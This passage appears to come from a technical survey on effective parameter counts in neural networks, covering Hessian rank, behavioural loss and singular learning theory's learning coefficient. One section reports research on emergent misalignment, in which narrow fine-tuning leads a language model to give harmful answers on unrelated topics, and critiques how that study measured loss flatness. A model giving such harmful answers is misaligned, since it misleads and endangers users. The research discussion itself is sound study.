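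*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for almost all parameters of a ReLU network, the rank on a given set of inputs (the number of linearly independent output gradients) is determined by which units are active on which inputs. To see how often random networks have flat directions beyond rescaling, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, estimated this rank for 5,000 random parameter settings of each of several architectures. At depth 4, the share of networks with the largest possible rank, and so no flat directions beyond rescaling, was 25% for width 5, 48% for width 10 and 66% for width 15. At depth 6 it was 1%, 3% and 5%. In these small networks, extra redundancy is common before training, and it becomes more common with depth and less common with width.

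### Deep linear networks

A network without activation functions multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. It can compute only linear functions, but its Hessian is simple enough to analyse exactly. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived its rank for squared error. Let p be the number of inputs, k the number of outputs and q the smallest width of any layer, counting the inputs and outputs as layers. If the input data vary in all p dimensions and every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, the Hessian rank at a perfect fit is

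q(p + k − q).

If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the rank equals pk, the number of entries in the matrix the network computes. If a hidden layer is narrower than both, the formula subtracts the freedom described earlier for products of matrices. For example, a network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 5 outputs has 45 weights and rank 36. The nine missing directions correspond to the entries of the 3 × 3 matrix g that can be inserted between its two layers.

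Singh and colleagues are better known for a different formula, in which the rank grows with the sum of the layer widths. It applies away from a perfect fit, for example at initialisation, where the term with the errors f − y is still present. For a network with M hidden units in total and ℓ weight matrices, the rank is then

2qM − ℓq² + q(p + k).

Singh and colleagues proved an upper bound slightly above this value and found that the formula itself matched every network they tested. They computed full Hessians in double precision, using images shrunk to 64 pixels to keep the networks small enough. The formulas give the following ranks for a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of equal width and 5 outputs:

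| Width of each hidden layer | Parameters | Rank at initialisation | Rank at a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 700 | 400 | 50 |
| 40 | 2,200 | 800 | 50 |
| 80 | 7,600 | 1,600 | 50 |

Each time the widths in the table double, the rank at initialisation doubles, but the number of parameters more than triples because it grows with products of neighbouring widths. Singh and colleagues interpret this rank as an effective number of parameters. But at initialisation the loss can fall as well as rise along the directions the rank counts, so it is not a count of constrained directions. As training reduces the errors, the rank falls towards its value at a perfect fit. Singh and colleagues observed this fall in a network trained to copy a linear function. At the minimum, 50 directions are constrained at every width in the table.

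Depth does not affect the number of uphill directions either. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) derives the same count from an explicit formula for the Hessian. If the input and output both have dimension p and no layer is narrower, only p² directions lead uphill. A network with m layers has at least mp² weights, so in a four-layer network at least three quarters of the directions are flat. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) uses this count, which is the rank of the Hessian, to test a way of estimating the rank without computing the Hessian. The method adds noise to gradient descent at a minimum and measures the average loss.

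All these results require the weight matrices to keep their full rank. The two-weight network, which is the smallest deep linear network, fails this condition at the origin of the cross.

Singh and colleagues proved much less for non-linear networks. With one hidden layer of M active ReLUs and no biases, the Hessian's rank at a perfect fit is at most pM + kM − M under mild conditions. The network has pM + kM weights, so the bound guarantees only one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit, as many as the rescalings account for. In numerical experiments, the Hessians of tanh and ReLU networks had many tiny eigenvalues where those of linear networks had exact zeros, and the linear formulas closely predicted the number of larger eigenvalues.

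### Networks that are not at a minimum

The Gram form assumes a perfect fit, but researchers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Even at a minimum, two networks with the same loss can compute different functions if one does better on some inputs and worse on others. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid both problems with the behavioural loss, which compares a network with parameters w to the trained network itself, with parameters w*:

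B(w) = average over inputs of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖².

The behavioural loss is zero at w*, so w* is a minimum by construction. The differences between the outputs are also zero there, so the Hessian of half the behavioural loss is exactly the Gram matrix, however badly the network performs its task. Zero behavioural loss requires the outputs to match on every input in the set, which is stricter than requiring the same training loss, so it cannot leave more free directions. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between predicted probabilities instead of squaring the difference between outputs.

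Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, measured how much the choice of loss matters. They trained small recurrent networks, with 4,611 parameters each, to remember the latest signal on each of three channels. After training, the training loss still had a nonzero gradient, and its Hessian had several hundred negative eigenvalues, while the Hessian of the behavioural loss had none. Huang and colleagues then took 300 steps along directions that were flat for one loss or the other, choosing those that raised the training loss fastest and correcting the weights after each step. The training loss grew about tenfold along its own flat directions, but stayed within 10% of its starting value along those of the behavioural loss.

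In a larger test, the internal representations of an image classifier with 22 million parameters were altered while either its outputs or its average loss on 512 images was held fixed. For the same amount of internal change, the classifier kept its top prediction on 99.3% of the images when its outputs were held fixed, and on 79.3% when only its average loss was. Many of the directions that preserve the average loss therefore change what the classifier predicts.

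With the behavioural loss we can compute a Hessian for any trained network, but we still have to decide which eigenvalues count as zero. In the recurrent networks, the eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude with no gap. The share of directions that counted as flat was 37% with a cutoff at one ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue and 99% with a cutoff at one hundredth. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reports that a large group of eigenvalues stays near zero even when there are far more samples than parameters, and traces this group to nearby, more symmetric versions of the network, in which many of these eigenvalues are exactly zero.

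Huang and colleagues also trained 75 convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-100 and found that the share of flat directions grew with width and shrank with the number of classes. Part of this trend follows from the design, because they used 512 images throughout, which limited the rank to 512 times the number of classes. For the narrowest network, this limit alone makes at least 95% of the directions flat with 7 classes and at least 37% with 100 classes.

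### The behavioural recovery rank

Instead of choosing a cutoff for the eigenvalues, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, choose a level of performance and count the directions needed to reach it. Their behavioural recovery rank takes four steps to compute:

1. Find the eigenvectors of the behavioural loss's Hessian at the trained parameters w* and order them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
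2. Take the displacement from a reference point, such as zero or the initial parameters, to w*.
3. Keep only the part of this displacement that lies along the first k eigenvectors, and add it to the reference point to get a new network.
4. Find the smallest k for which the new network's error is below a chosen tolerance.

An alternative version asks for a chosen fraction of the trained network's improvement over the reference point.

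Matveev and colleagues tested the measure on a task of known complexity. A randomly generated ReLU network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs served as the teacher. They trained student networks with 3 to 20 hidden units to reproduce the teacher's outputs from 2,048 examples, and repeated the experiment with five different teachers. Each hidden unit adds 21 parameters to a student: 10 incoming weights, 10 outgoing weights and a bias.

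While the students were narrower than the teacher, each added unit raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions on average. Once they were as wide as the teacher, each added unit raised it by only 1.7. Matveev and colleagues had predicted that the slope would change at width 10. Their estimate from the data was 9.5, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3, and it stayed between 9.4 and 10.9 when they changed the number of inputs or outputs or added noise. This is strong evidence that the recovery rank depends on the complexity of the task and not just on the size of the network.

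Matveev and colleagues then compared it with pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. One method removed the smallest weights, another removed whole units, and a third, Optimal Brain Damage, removed the weights whose removal would matter least according to the diagonal of the Hessian. All three had to keep more and more parameters as the students grew wider than the teacher. They conclude that the extra redundancy lies in combinations of parameters and does not show up in individual weights or units.

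A further experiment qualifies this conclusion. When the best output weights were recalculated after each removal, the number of parameters kept by unit removal stopped growing with width, but the number kept by the other two methods continued to grow. So part of the gap arose because the remaining weights had not been adjusted to compensate for the missing ones. The eigenvectors also can't be used directly to compress a network, since storing each one takes as much space as storing the whole model.

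The recovery rank did not level off on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Matveev and colleagues trained one network at each of five widths from 32 to 160, with 26,506 to 152,970 parameters. The rank stayed a small fraction of the parameter count but grew roughly in proportion to it. They say this is consistent with the networks still being too small for the task. Accuracy gives that explanation little support, since it was almost the same at width 64 (96.7%) as at width 160 (96.9%). The choice of reference point may also have contributed. They used the initial parameters as the reference point on MNIST but zero in the main student experiments. When they used the initial parameters for the students too, the rank levelled off less.

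The levelling-off also disappears when the tolerance is strict. The number of directions needed to recover 98% of the students' improvement continued to grow with width, because many directions with small eigenvalues began to matter. Rescaling a ReLU network generally changes the leading eigenvectors, so it can change the recovery rank even though the function and the Hessian rank stay the same. The Hessian describes the behavioural loss only near w*, and a network rebuilt from a few directions can be far from it. For students wider than the teacher, the quadratic approximation overestimated the loss when few directions were kept and underestimated it when many were.

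## How higher-order terms constrain flat directions

Suppose we force both weights of the two-weight network to be equal, so that f(x) = w²x, and set the target slope to zero. The excess loss is then K(w) = w⁴. Its second derivative at the minimum w = 0 is zero, so the Hessian rank and MacKay's soft count are both zero. Yet w is not free, because the loss rises to 0.0625 at w = 0.5 and to 1 at w = 1. As *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* points out, an effective dimension of zero would suggest a loss that is zero everywhere.

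### Counting a direction by its leading power

We can get a better count for w by measuring how fast the low-loss interval shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. For K = w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). For K = w⁴, the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4). Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shortens the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10.

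An ordinary parameter has exponent 1/2 and counts as one. For w⁴ the exponent is 1/4, so w counts as half a parameter. In general, w^(2k) gives an interval of length 2ε^(1/(2k)), so w counts as 1/k of a parameter. A coefficient doesn't change the count. The interval for K = 16w⁴ is half as long as the one for w⁴ at every tolerance, but it shrinks at the same rate.

The Bayesian penalty changes in the same proportion. Substituting w = n^(−1/4)v gives

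∫ e^(−nw⁴) dw = n^(−1/4) ∫ e^(−v⁴) dv,

so this direction adds ¼ log n to the penalty. Going from 100 to 10,000 data points adds about 1.15, compared with 2.3 for an ordinary parameter.

The leading power along a straight line through a minimum is always even. Near the minimum, the loss at distance t along the line is roughly ct^p, where p is the lowest power with a non-zero coefficient. If p were odd, ct^p would be negative on one side of the minimum, so the loss there would be lower than at the minimum. At a perfect fit, the power is also even because the loss depends on the square of the output change. With Gaussian noise of variance one, K is half the average squared difference between the outputs, so an output change of order t^m raises the loss by order t^(2m). In the example, the output w²x changes at second order and the loss at fourth. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients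 in Semi-Regular Models*, proves the same doubling for models in general, using the log-probability of each data point in place of the output.

Watanabe's theory assumes that K is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near the minimum. Under this assumption, the line is free if every power has a zero coefficient. Without it, a loss such as e^(−1/t²) could rise away from t = 0 even though all its derivatives there are zero.

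### When contributions add

For two weights with K = w₁² + w₂⁴, substituting w₁ = ε^(1/2)v₁ and w₂ = ε^(1/4)v₂ turns the condition K < ε into v₁² + v₂⁴ < 1, which doesn't involve ε. The low-loss region therefore has an area of about 3.50 in the new variables and about 3.50 × ε^(3/4) in the old ones. The exponent 3/4 is the sum of 1/2 from w₁ and 1/4 from w₂. The effective parameter count is twice the exponent, so the two weights count as 1.5 parameters.

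Exponents add in this way whenever K is a sum of separate powers, one for each weight. *Oscillatory Integral Decay, Sublevel Set Growth, and the Newton Polyhedron* (Greenblatt, 2008) gives the example x⁴ + y² + z², whose exponent of 5/4 corresponds to 2.5 effective parameters. Adding a term tx² with t > 0 raises the exponent to 3/2, however small t is, because tx² exceeds x⁴ when |x| is below √t. With t = 0.01, tx² is the larger term only when the two terms together contribute less than 0.0002 to the loss.

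Kurumadani describes a statistical model with a fourth-order direction. Someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The parameters are the two coins' probabilities of heads, and both coins are actually fair. Raising both probabilities changes the average number of heads, so the loss rises quadratically. Raising one by t and lowering the other by t leaves the average unchanged, but the probabilities of no heads and of two heads each rise from ¼ to ¼ + t². Because the probabilities change only at second order, the loss rises as 8t⁴, and the model has 1.5 effective parameters.

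For H coins with fixed chances of being picked, Kurumadani proves that the exponent is (H + 1)/4. One combination of the parameters counts as one effective parameter, and the other H − 1 count as half each. So a model with ten coins has 5.5 effective parameters, even though only one parameter setting reproduces the true distribution.

### Where two valleys cross

If the network's two weights, x and y, can again differ, the loss with target slope zero is K = x²y². The loss is zero along both axes, so adding their contributions gives a count of zero parameters. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the loss along each one is t⁴/4, where t is the distance from the origin, and their contributions add up to one parameter. The count therefore depends on which pair of directions we choose. We can't use the Hessian to choose the pair, because it is zero at the origin and every direction is an eigenvector.

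The low-loss area does not depend on the directions of the axes. Inside the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |xy| < √ε. Consider the quarter of the square where both weights are positive. When x is below √ε, any y up to 1 satisfies the condition, which gives an area of √ε. When x is larger, y can be at most √ε/x, and integrating this height from x = √ε to x = 1 gives √ε log(1/√ε). The area for all four quarters is

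√ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε)).

The exponent is 1/2, so the two weights together count as one parameter. Doubling x halves the largest allowed y, so each doubling of x adds the same area. The logarithm appears because the number of doublings between √ε and 1 grows as log(1/ε). At ε = 0.0001, the area is 0.224, compared with 0.04 for K = x² in the same square.

The weights' contributions can't be added when the loss is a product such as w₁²w₂⁴, because it is low when either weight is small, whereas w₁² + w₂⁴ is low only when both are. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the exponent for this product as 1/4, so the two weights count as half a parameter, compared with 1.5 for the sum. Most of the low-loss area lies where w₂ is small, because the fourth power keeps the loss low over a wider range of w₂.

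Muta and Imaizumi calculate the effective parameter count for a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and 26 weights, whose target needs only one hidden unit. At one of its minima, the other hidden unit is idle because all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. The Hessian has rank 12 there, but the effective count is 14. The idle unit affects the output only through products of its incoming and outgoing weights. Movements along the 12 constrained directions can cancel some of these products, leaving the products of two incoming weights with nine outgoing weights. The loss stays low if either group of weights is close to zero. Keeping the group of two small restricts the parameters less, so the idle unit adds two to the 12 from the Hessian.

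### Where a valley curves

The loss K = (x − y²)² shows a different failure. Multiplied out, it is

K = x² − 2xy² + y⁴.

The Hessian of the loss (x − y²)² at the origin has eigenvalue 2 along the x-axis and 0 along the y-axis. The loss is zero everywhere on the curve x = y², which touches the y-axis at the origin. If we use u = x − y² as a coordinate in place of x, the loss is u² and does not depend on y, so the exponent is 1/2, or one effective parameter. The y⁴ rise in the loss along the y-axis would wrongly suggest an exponent of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, or 1.5 effective parameters.

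This substitution slides each point sideways by an amount that depends only on y, so it preserves area. For y between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is exactly 4√ε. The exponent is therefore 1/2, and the effective parameter count is one. At ε = 0.0001, the area is 0.04, about eleven times the area for x² + y⁴.

The loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from the origin along the y-axis and quadratically along every other straight line through the origin, so checking more straight lines would not reveal the free curve.

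The count of 1.5 is wrong because it leaves out the cubic term −2xy², which can cancel the other two terms of K even when both weights are small. On the curve x = y², the three terms are y⁴, −2y⁴ and y⁴, which add up to zero. In the region where x² + y⁴ is below ε, x is at most of order ε^(1/2) and y of order ε^(1/4), so xy² can be of order ε, the same as x² and y⁴. A cubic term x²y would be at most of order ε^(5/4), too small to affect the exponent.

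To see when the cancellation is complete, give the cubic term an arbitrary coefficient b and complete the square:

x² + bxy² + y⁴ = (x + by²/2)² + (1 − b²/4)y⁴.

The cubic term reduces the coefficient of y⁴ by b²/4. If |b| < 2, the coefficient stays positive and the exponent is 3/4. If |b| = 2, the coefficient is zero and the exponent drops to 1/2. If |b| > 2, the loss is negative at some points near the origin, so the origin is not a minimum.

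The table compares the counts for these losses:

| Loss K | Count from adding the axes | Low-loss area shrinks as | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 | ε | 2 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1.5 | ε^(3/4) | 1.5 |
| x²y² | 0 | ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | ε^(1/4) | 0.5 |
| (x − y²)² | 1.5 | ε^(1/2) | 1 |

### When the leading powers give the right count

A flat direction may change the outputs at second order, but if a small movement along the constrained directions can undo that change, the fourth-order rise in the loss disappears. Kurumadani turns this into a condition for counting directions. Suppose the model has d parameters, of which r directions change the predictions at first order and the others change them only at order m. If no combination of the first-order changes equals the leading change along any of the other directions, the effective count is

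r + (d − r)/m.

In the network tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x) with both weights equal to 1, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same small amount is a flat direction because it leaves the output unchanged to first order. If we change each weight by 0.1 in this way, we can restore the output at x = 1 by raising both weights by another 0.0076, but the output at x = 2 is then still too low by about 0.003. Because no single correction restores the output at both inputs, the flat direction counts as half a parameter, and the network has 1.5 effective parameters. If every input were equal to 1, the correction would be complete and the network would have one effective parameter.

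When the condition fails, Kurumadani replaces each constrained coordinate with one that includes the compensating movement, such as u = x − y², and then examines the next order. For K = (x − y²)² + y⁶, this removes the apparent fourth-order rise and leaves u² + y⁶, so the effective count is 1 + 1/3 instead of 1.5. Kurumadani shows that for two parameters and a non-zero Fisher matrix, the count is either 1 + 1/m for a whole number m, or exactly 1 when the second direction leads to a free curve. This result does not cover the origin of the cross, where the Fisher matrix is zero.

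A graphical rule can also predict the exponent, using all the powers in the Taylor expansion, including those of mixed terms. In two variables, each term x^p y^q corresponds to the point (p, q). The rule uses the smallest convex region that contains each point and everything above and to the right of it. If the diagonal from the origin enters this region at (D, D), the predicted exponent is 1/D. The rule gives 3/4 for x² + y⁴ and correctly gives 1/2 for x²y². It wrongly gives 3/4 for (x − y²)², because the cubic term's point (1, 2) lies on the line between (2, 0) and (0, 4) and so doesn't change the region.

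The rule goes back to Alexander Varchenko. Greenblatt proves that it never underestimates the exponent, in any number of variables, and determines exactly when it overestimates the exponent in two variables. The rule also depends on the coordinates, which *Log-canonical thresholds in real and complex dimension 2* (2017) illustrates with powers of y − x. For (y − x)⁴ the rule gives 1/2, but if we use y − x as a coordinate, the loss is a single fourth power and the exponent is 1/4. In two variables, there are always coordinates in which the rule is correct, and *On adapted coordinate systems* (2007) constructs them for analytic functions from the curves on which the function is zero. Greenblatt leaves open when such coordinates exist in higher dimensions, so the rule offers no general method for networks. Muta and Imaizumi use coordinates that separate the loss into r squares and a remainder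 with no second-order terms, but the remainder can still contain crossings and curved valleys.

### Measuring the exponent in a language model

The leading power along one line is easy to measure because it requires only the loss at a few points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with about 14 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the training moves the model along a direction in which the loss is flat, so there is little gradient to oppose the change.

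Nadaf tested eight directions in weight space, built from the weight changes of three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The measurement had three steps:

1. Move the original model's weights along one direction by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 units.
2. At each distance, compare the changed model's next-token probabilities with the original's on 64 texts of 512 tokens each. The average divergence between them serves as the behavioural loss.
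3. Plot the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the distance. The slope β estimates the leading power, and the direction contributes 1/β to the learning coefficient.

Nadaf gives three reasons for measuring an exponent instead of a curvature. First, the quadratic term is zero along a flat direction, so measuring the curvature there gives only noise. Second, the size of the curvature can move in the opposite direction from the degeneracy it is supposed to detect. Third, the rescaling objection raised by Dinh and colleagues applies to curvature.

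The median exponent was 2.001 for the eight directions and 2.002 for a matched random set. When Nadaf fitted artificial losses that grew as the fourth power, the result was 4.00, so the fitting procedure can return exponents above 2. This check did not involve the model, so it does not show that the full measurement would detect a flat direction in the weights. The total curvature of the eight directions was 6.92 times that of the random set, so changes along them affect the model's predictions more than random changes do.

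The exponents show that none of the eight tested lines is flat, but a combination of them could still be, so they don't establish Nadaf's conclusion that the set has no flat direction. For example, with K = (x − y)², both axes have exponent 2, but the loss is zero along x = y. The random directions don't rule this out either. Even in a highly singular model, a random direction almost always has some component along a constrained direction, which is enough to give an exponent of 2. Nadaf also estimated the low-loss volume for all eight directions together, which could have revealed a flat combination. The estimate was about 0.0006, whereas eight ordinary directions should give 4. Nadaf attributes this to a sampling setting that kept the weights too close to their starting point, and uses the result only for comparison with the random set.

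Even a measured exponent of 4 would not have shown that a direction contributes 1/4 to the learning coefficient, because the exponent can depend on the choice of coordinates. Nadaf states that reparameterisation does not change the exponent, which is true of rescaling but not of curved changes of coordinates. For example, K = (x − y²)² equals y⁴ along the y-axis, so the exponent there is 4. Substituting u = x − y² gives K = u², which does not depend on y, so the new y direction contributes nothing.

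### The cost of higher derivatives

Detecting such cancellations requires mixed derivatives, which relate the flat directions to the constrained ones. A model with d parameters has d³ third derivatives and d⁴ fourth derivatives, or 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ for a million parameters. Many of these are equal because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, but this reduces the totals only by factors of about 6 and 24. Even the 2,181-parameter classifier that Maddox and colleagues studied has about 1.7 billion distinct third derivatives and 945 billion distinct fourth derivatives.

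We also can't safely truncate the Taylor expansion at any fixed order. The losses (x − y²)² and (x − y²)² + y¹⁰⁰ have the same derivatives at the origin up to order 99, but only the first stays at zero along the curve x = y². Their effective parameter counts are 1 and 1.02. The difference of 0.02 is negligible for one direction, but a million such directions would add 20,000 to the total.

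## How shrinking volume defines the learning coefficient

Counting parameters by direction gives different answers in different coordinates, and derivatives of any fixed order can miss a constraint. Singular learning theory avoids both problems by measuring volume. The low-loss volume V(ε) is the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose excess loss is below the tolerance ε. If the loss is analytic, this volume always shrinks in the same way as ε goes to zero:

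V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. The effective parameter count is 2λ.

### Volume and bits

In a regular model, the loss near the minimum is ½(μ₁u₁² + … + μ_d u_d²), where every eigenvalue μᵢ is positive. The parameters with loss below ε fill an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/μᵢ) from the minimum along axis i. Its volume is proportional to the product of these d lengths, so it shrinks as ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the effective parameter count is d. The eigenvalues affect only the constant c.

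If the loss is quadratic in r directions and doesn't depend on the others, the low-loss region shrinks in only those r directions as ε decreases, so λ = r/2 and the effective parameter count is r. For K = x²y², whose zero set is a cross, the low-loss area is √ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Murfet and colleagues extract the exponent λ by comparing the volumes at two tolerances. Halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, so the base-2 logarithm of that factor estimates λ. The estimate converges slowly when m is greater than 1. For the cross, where the true value is 0.5, the estimate is 0.41 at ε = 0.0001 and only 0.47 at ε = 10⁻¹².

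Lau and colleagues interpret the same ratio in bits. If we know that a parameter lies in some region, one bit is enough to specify which half it is in, so narrowing the region to volume V(ε) takes one bit per halving. Halving a small tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ and therefore takes λ more bits. Each ordinary parameter accounts for half a bit, because its interval has to become √2 times shorter. Making the tolerance four times smaller takes one bit for each ordinary parameter and 2λ bits in total. The effective parameter count is therefore the number of further bits needed to bring the loss four times closer to its minimum.

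### Normal crossing form

The exponent is easy to find when the loss is a product of even powers of the coordinates, K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), possibly multiplied by a positive function. Mathematicians call this normal crossing form because the minima are coordinate planes that cross at right angles.

We usually have to change coordinates to reach this form, and the change may stretch or squeeze volume. Suppose the volume factor is also a product of powers, |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d). For a single coordinate, u^(2k) is below ε when |u| is below ε^(1/(2k)). The volume of this interval, including the factor |u|^h, is

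2 ∫ u^h du = 2 ε^((h+1)/(2k)) / (h + 1),

with the integral running from 0 to ε^(1/(2k)). So one coordinate on its own has exponent (h + 1)/(2k).

With several coordinates, the product is small whenever any one of its factors is small. The part of the low-loss region that shrinks most slowly comes to dominate, so

λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ),

where the minimum is over all coordinates that appear in K. The multiplicity m is the number of coordinates that share this minimum. For x²y⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For x²y² both candidates are 1/2, and this tie produces the logarithm in the area.

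### Hironaka's theorem

A loss such as x² + y⁴ is not a product of powers. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved a theorem, known as resolution of singularities, which implies that suitable new coordinates always exist. *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024), a set of lecture slides, states it for analytic functions. The theorem gives a new space and a map from it to the parameter space. Near every point of the new space, the loss and the volume factor are each a product of powers times a function that is never zero. Away from the minima, the map matches the points of the two spaces one to one. At the minima, it can collapse a curve or surface to a single point, which is how it separates valleys that cross.

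If the new space needs several overlapping coordinate systems, we apply the rule in each and take the smallest result. There are many ways to resolve the same loss, but they all give the same λ, because the volume in the original parameter space does not depend on the choice.

For x² + y⁴, the substitution x = t²v, y = t gives K = t⁴(v² + 1). The factor in brackets is always positive, and the volume factor is t². The rule gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, the exponent we found earlier by rescaling. This substitution leaves out the x-axis, but x = ±t², y = tv covers it and also gives 3/4.

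### A worked blow-up

Consider a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The input passes through a weight a to the hidden unit, whose outgoing weights are b and c, so the outputs are abx and acx. If the target is zero and the inputs again have mean square 2, the excess loss is

K = a²(b² + c²).

The loss is zero on the plane a = 0, where the hidden unit receives no signal, and on the line b = c = 0, where the hidden unit has no effect on the outputs. The plane and the line meet at the origin.

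The sum b² + c² keeps K from being in normal crossing form. We can remove it with a blow-up, which replaces each point of the line b = c = 0 with the set of all directions from which b and c can approach that point. To do this, write c = bv, where v is the slope of the direction. Then

K = a²b²(1 + v²),

which is in normal crossing form. For a fixed b, changing v by a small amount changes c by |b| times that amount, so the volume factor is |b|. The coordinate a contributes (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, and b contributes (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The smaller value is 1/2 and only a attains it, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at the origin. The substitution leaves out the direction in which b stays at zero, but exchanging the roles of b and c covers it and gives the same answer.

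We can check this by computing the volume directly. The parameters with |a| ≤ 1, b² + c² ≤ 1 and loss below ε have volume 4π√ε − 2πε. Both candidate exponents, 1/2 and 1, appear in this formula, and the term with the smaller exponent dominates for small ε.

The table compares λ with half the Hessian rank at the three kinds of minimum:

| Minimum | Half the Hessian rank | λ | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
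| Only a = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only b = c = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The origin | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

At the first two kinds of minimum, the loss is quadratic in the constrained directions and constant in the others, so λ is half the rank of the Hessian. At the origin, the Hessian is zero, yet the network still has one effective parameter. The network can keep its outputs near zero by constraining either a alone or both b and c. Both options are available at the origin, and the one with fewer constraints determines the number of effective parameters.

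λ can also be lower where valleys cross than elsewhere along them. Pepin Lehalleur gives the example x²y²(x + y)², whose minima are three lines through the origin. On each line away from the origin, λ is 1/2. The blow-up y = xv turns the loss into x⁶v²(1 + v)² with volume factor |x|, so at the origin λ = (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

Finding a resolution by hand soon becomes impractical. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ for any polynomial loss in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows no faster than the square of the polynomial's degree. For networks with more weights, mathematicians know the exact value of λ only for a few families.

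### Properties of λ

Many texts define λ with the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior. For positive z the integral is finite. For negative z the integrand is infinite at the minima, and the integral itself becomes infinite once z falls to −λ. For K = w² between −1 and 1, with φ set to 1, the integral is 2/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2. For w⁴ it is 2/(4z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/4. This is the threshold in λ's other name, the real log canonical threshold. For the cross, the integral is the square of 2/(2z + 1), and m = 2 is the power to which the vanishing factor appears in the denominator.

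The normal crossing rule divides one whole number by another, so λ is always rational. It does not have to be a multiple of 1/2, as the exponents 3/4 and 1/3 show.

Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient also stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near a given minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that lies between two positive constants, so it can change c but not the exponent or the power of the logarithm. In the two-weight network with target slope 1, for example, λ is 1/2 at every minimum, although the non-zero Hessian eigenvalue varies. Weighting the volume by a smooth positive prior leaves λ unchanged for the same reason. The argument does not apply to a blow-up, whose volume factor is zero at some points, so the rule has to include the powers hⱼ.

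### Local and global coefficients

The local learning coefficient of a minimum measures how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks in a small ball around it. The global coefficient measures the same rate over the whole parameter space, relative to the lowest loss there. It equals the smallest local coefficient among the minima with that lowest loss, because the region that shrinks most slowly eventually makes up most of the total volume. The three-weight network has a global coefficient of 1/2, although the local coefficient is 1 along most of the line b = c = 0.

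The ball has to be small enough to exclude minima more degenerate than the one at its center. Around the point (0.1, 0, 0), where a is 0.1, a ball of radius 0.05 gives a coefficient of 1. A ball of radius 0.2 reaches the plane a = 0 and gives 1/2.

### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient is important for statistics because it determines how the free energy grows. Ignoring sampling noise, the penalty part of the free energy is −log Z, where Z is the integral of e^(−nK) over the prior. A parameter contributes almost fully to Z if its excess loss is well below 1/n and almost nothing if its excess loss is well above 1/n. Up to a constant factor, Z is therefore the low-loss volume at tolerance 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm and adding the fit term gives Watanabe's formula,

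F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L is the training loss at the best parameter. The error stays bounded as n grows. BIC has ½d log n in place of the last two terms, so in a singular model 2λ replaces d. For the three-weight network learning zero from 10,000 data points, BIC's penalty is 13.8, while λ log n is 4.6.

The multiplicity makes a noticeable difference at ordinary data sizes. On the cross, λ log n is also 4.6 for 10,000 data points, but the double logarithm subtracts 2.2 from it.

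Most of the work in Watanabe's proof goes into the sampling noise. In Pepin Lehalleur's outline, the excess training loss, summed over the data, is

nK − √(nK) ξ,

where ξ is a random quantity. Near a crossing, it is hard to control ξ in the original coordinates, but after a resolution of singularities it behaves like ordinary Gaussian noise. The parameters that matter most have nK of about 1, so there the noise is of about the same size as the loss itself. It changes the bounded part of the free energy but not the coefficient of log n.

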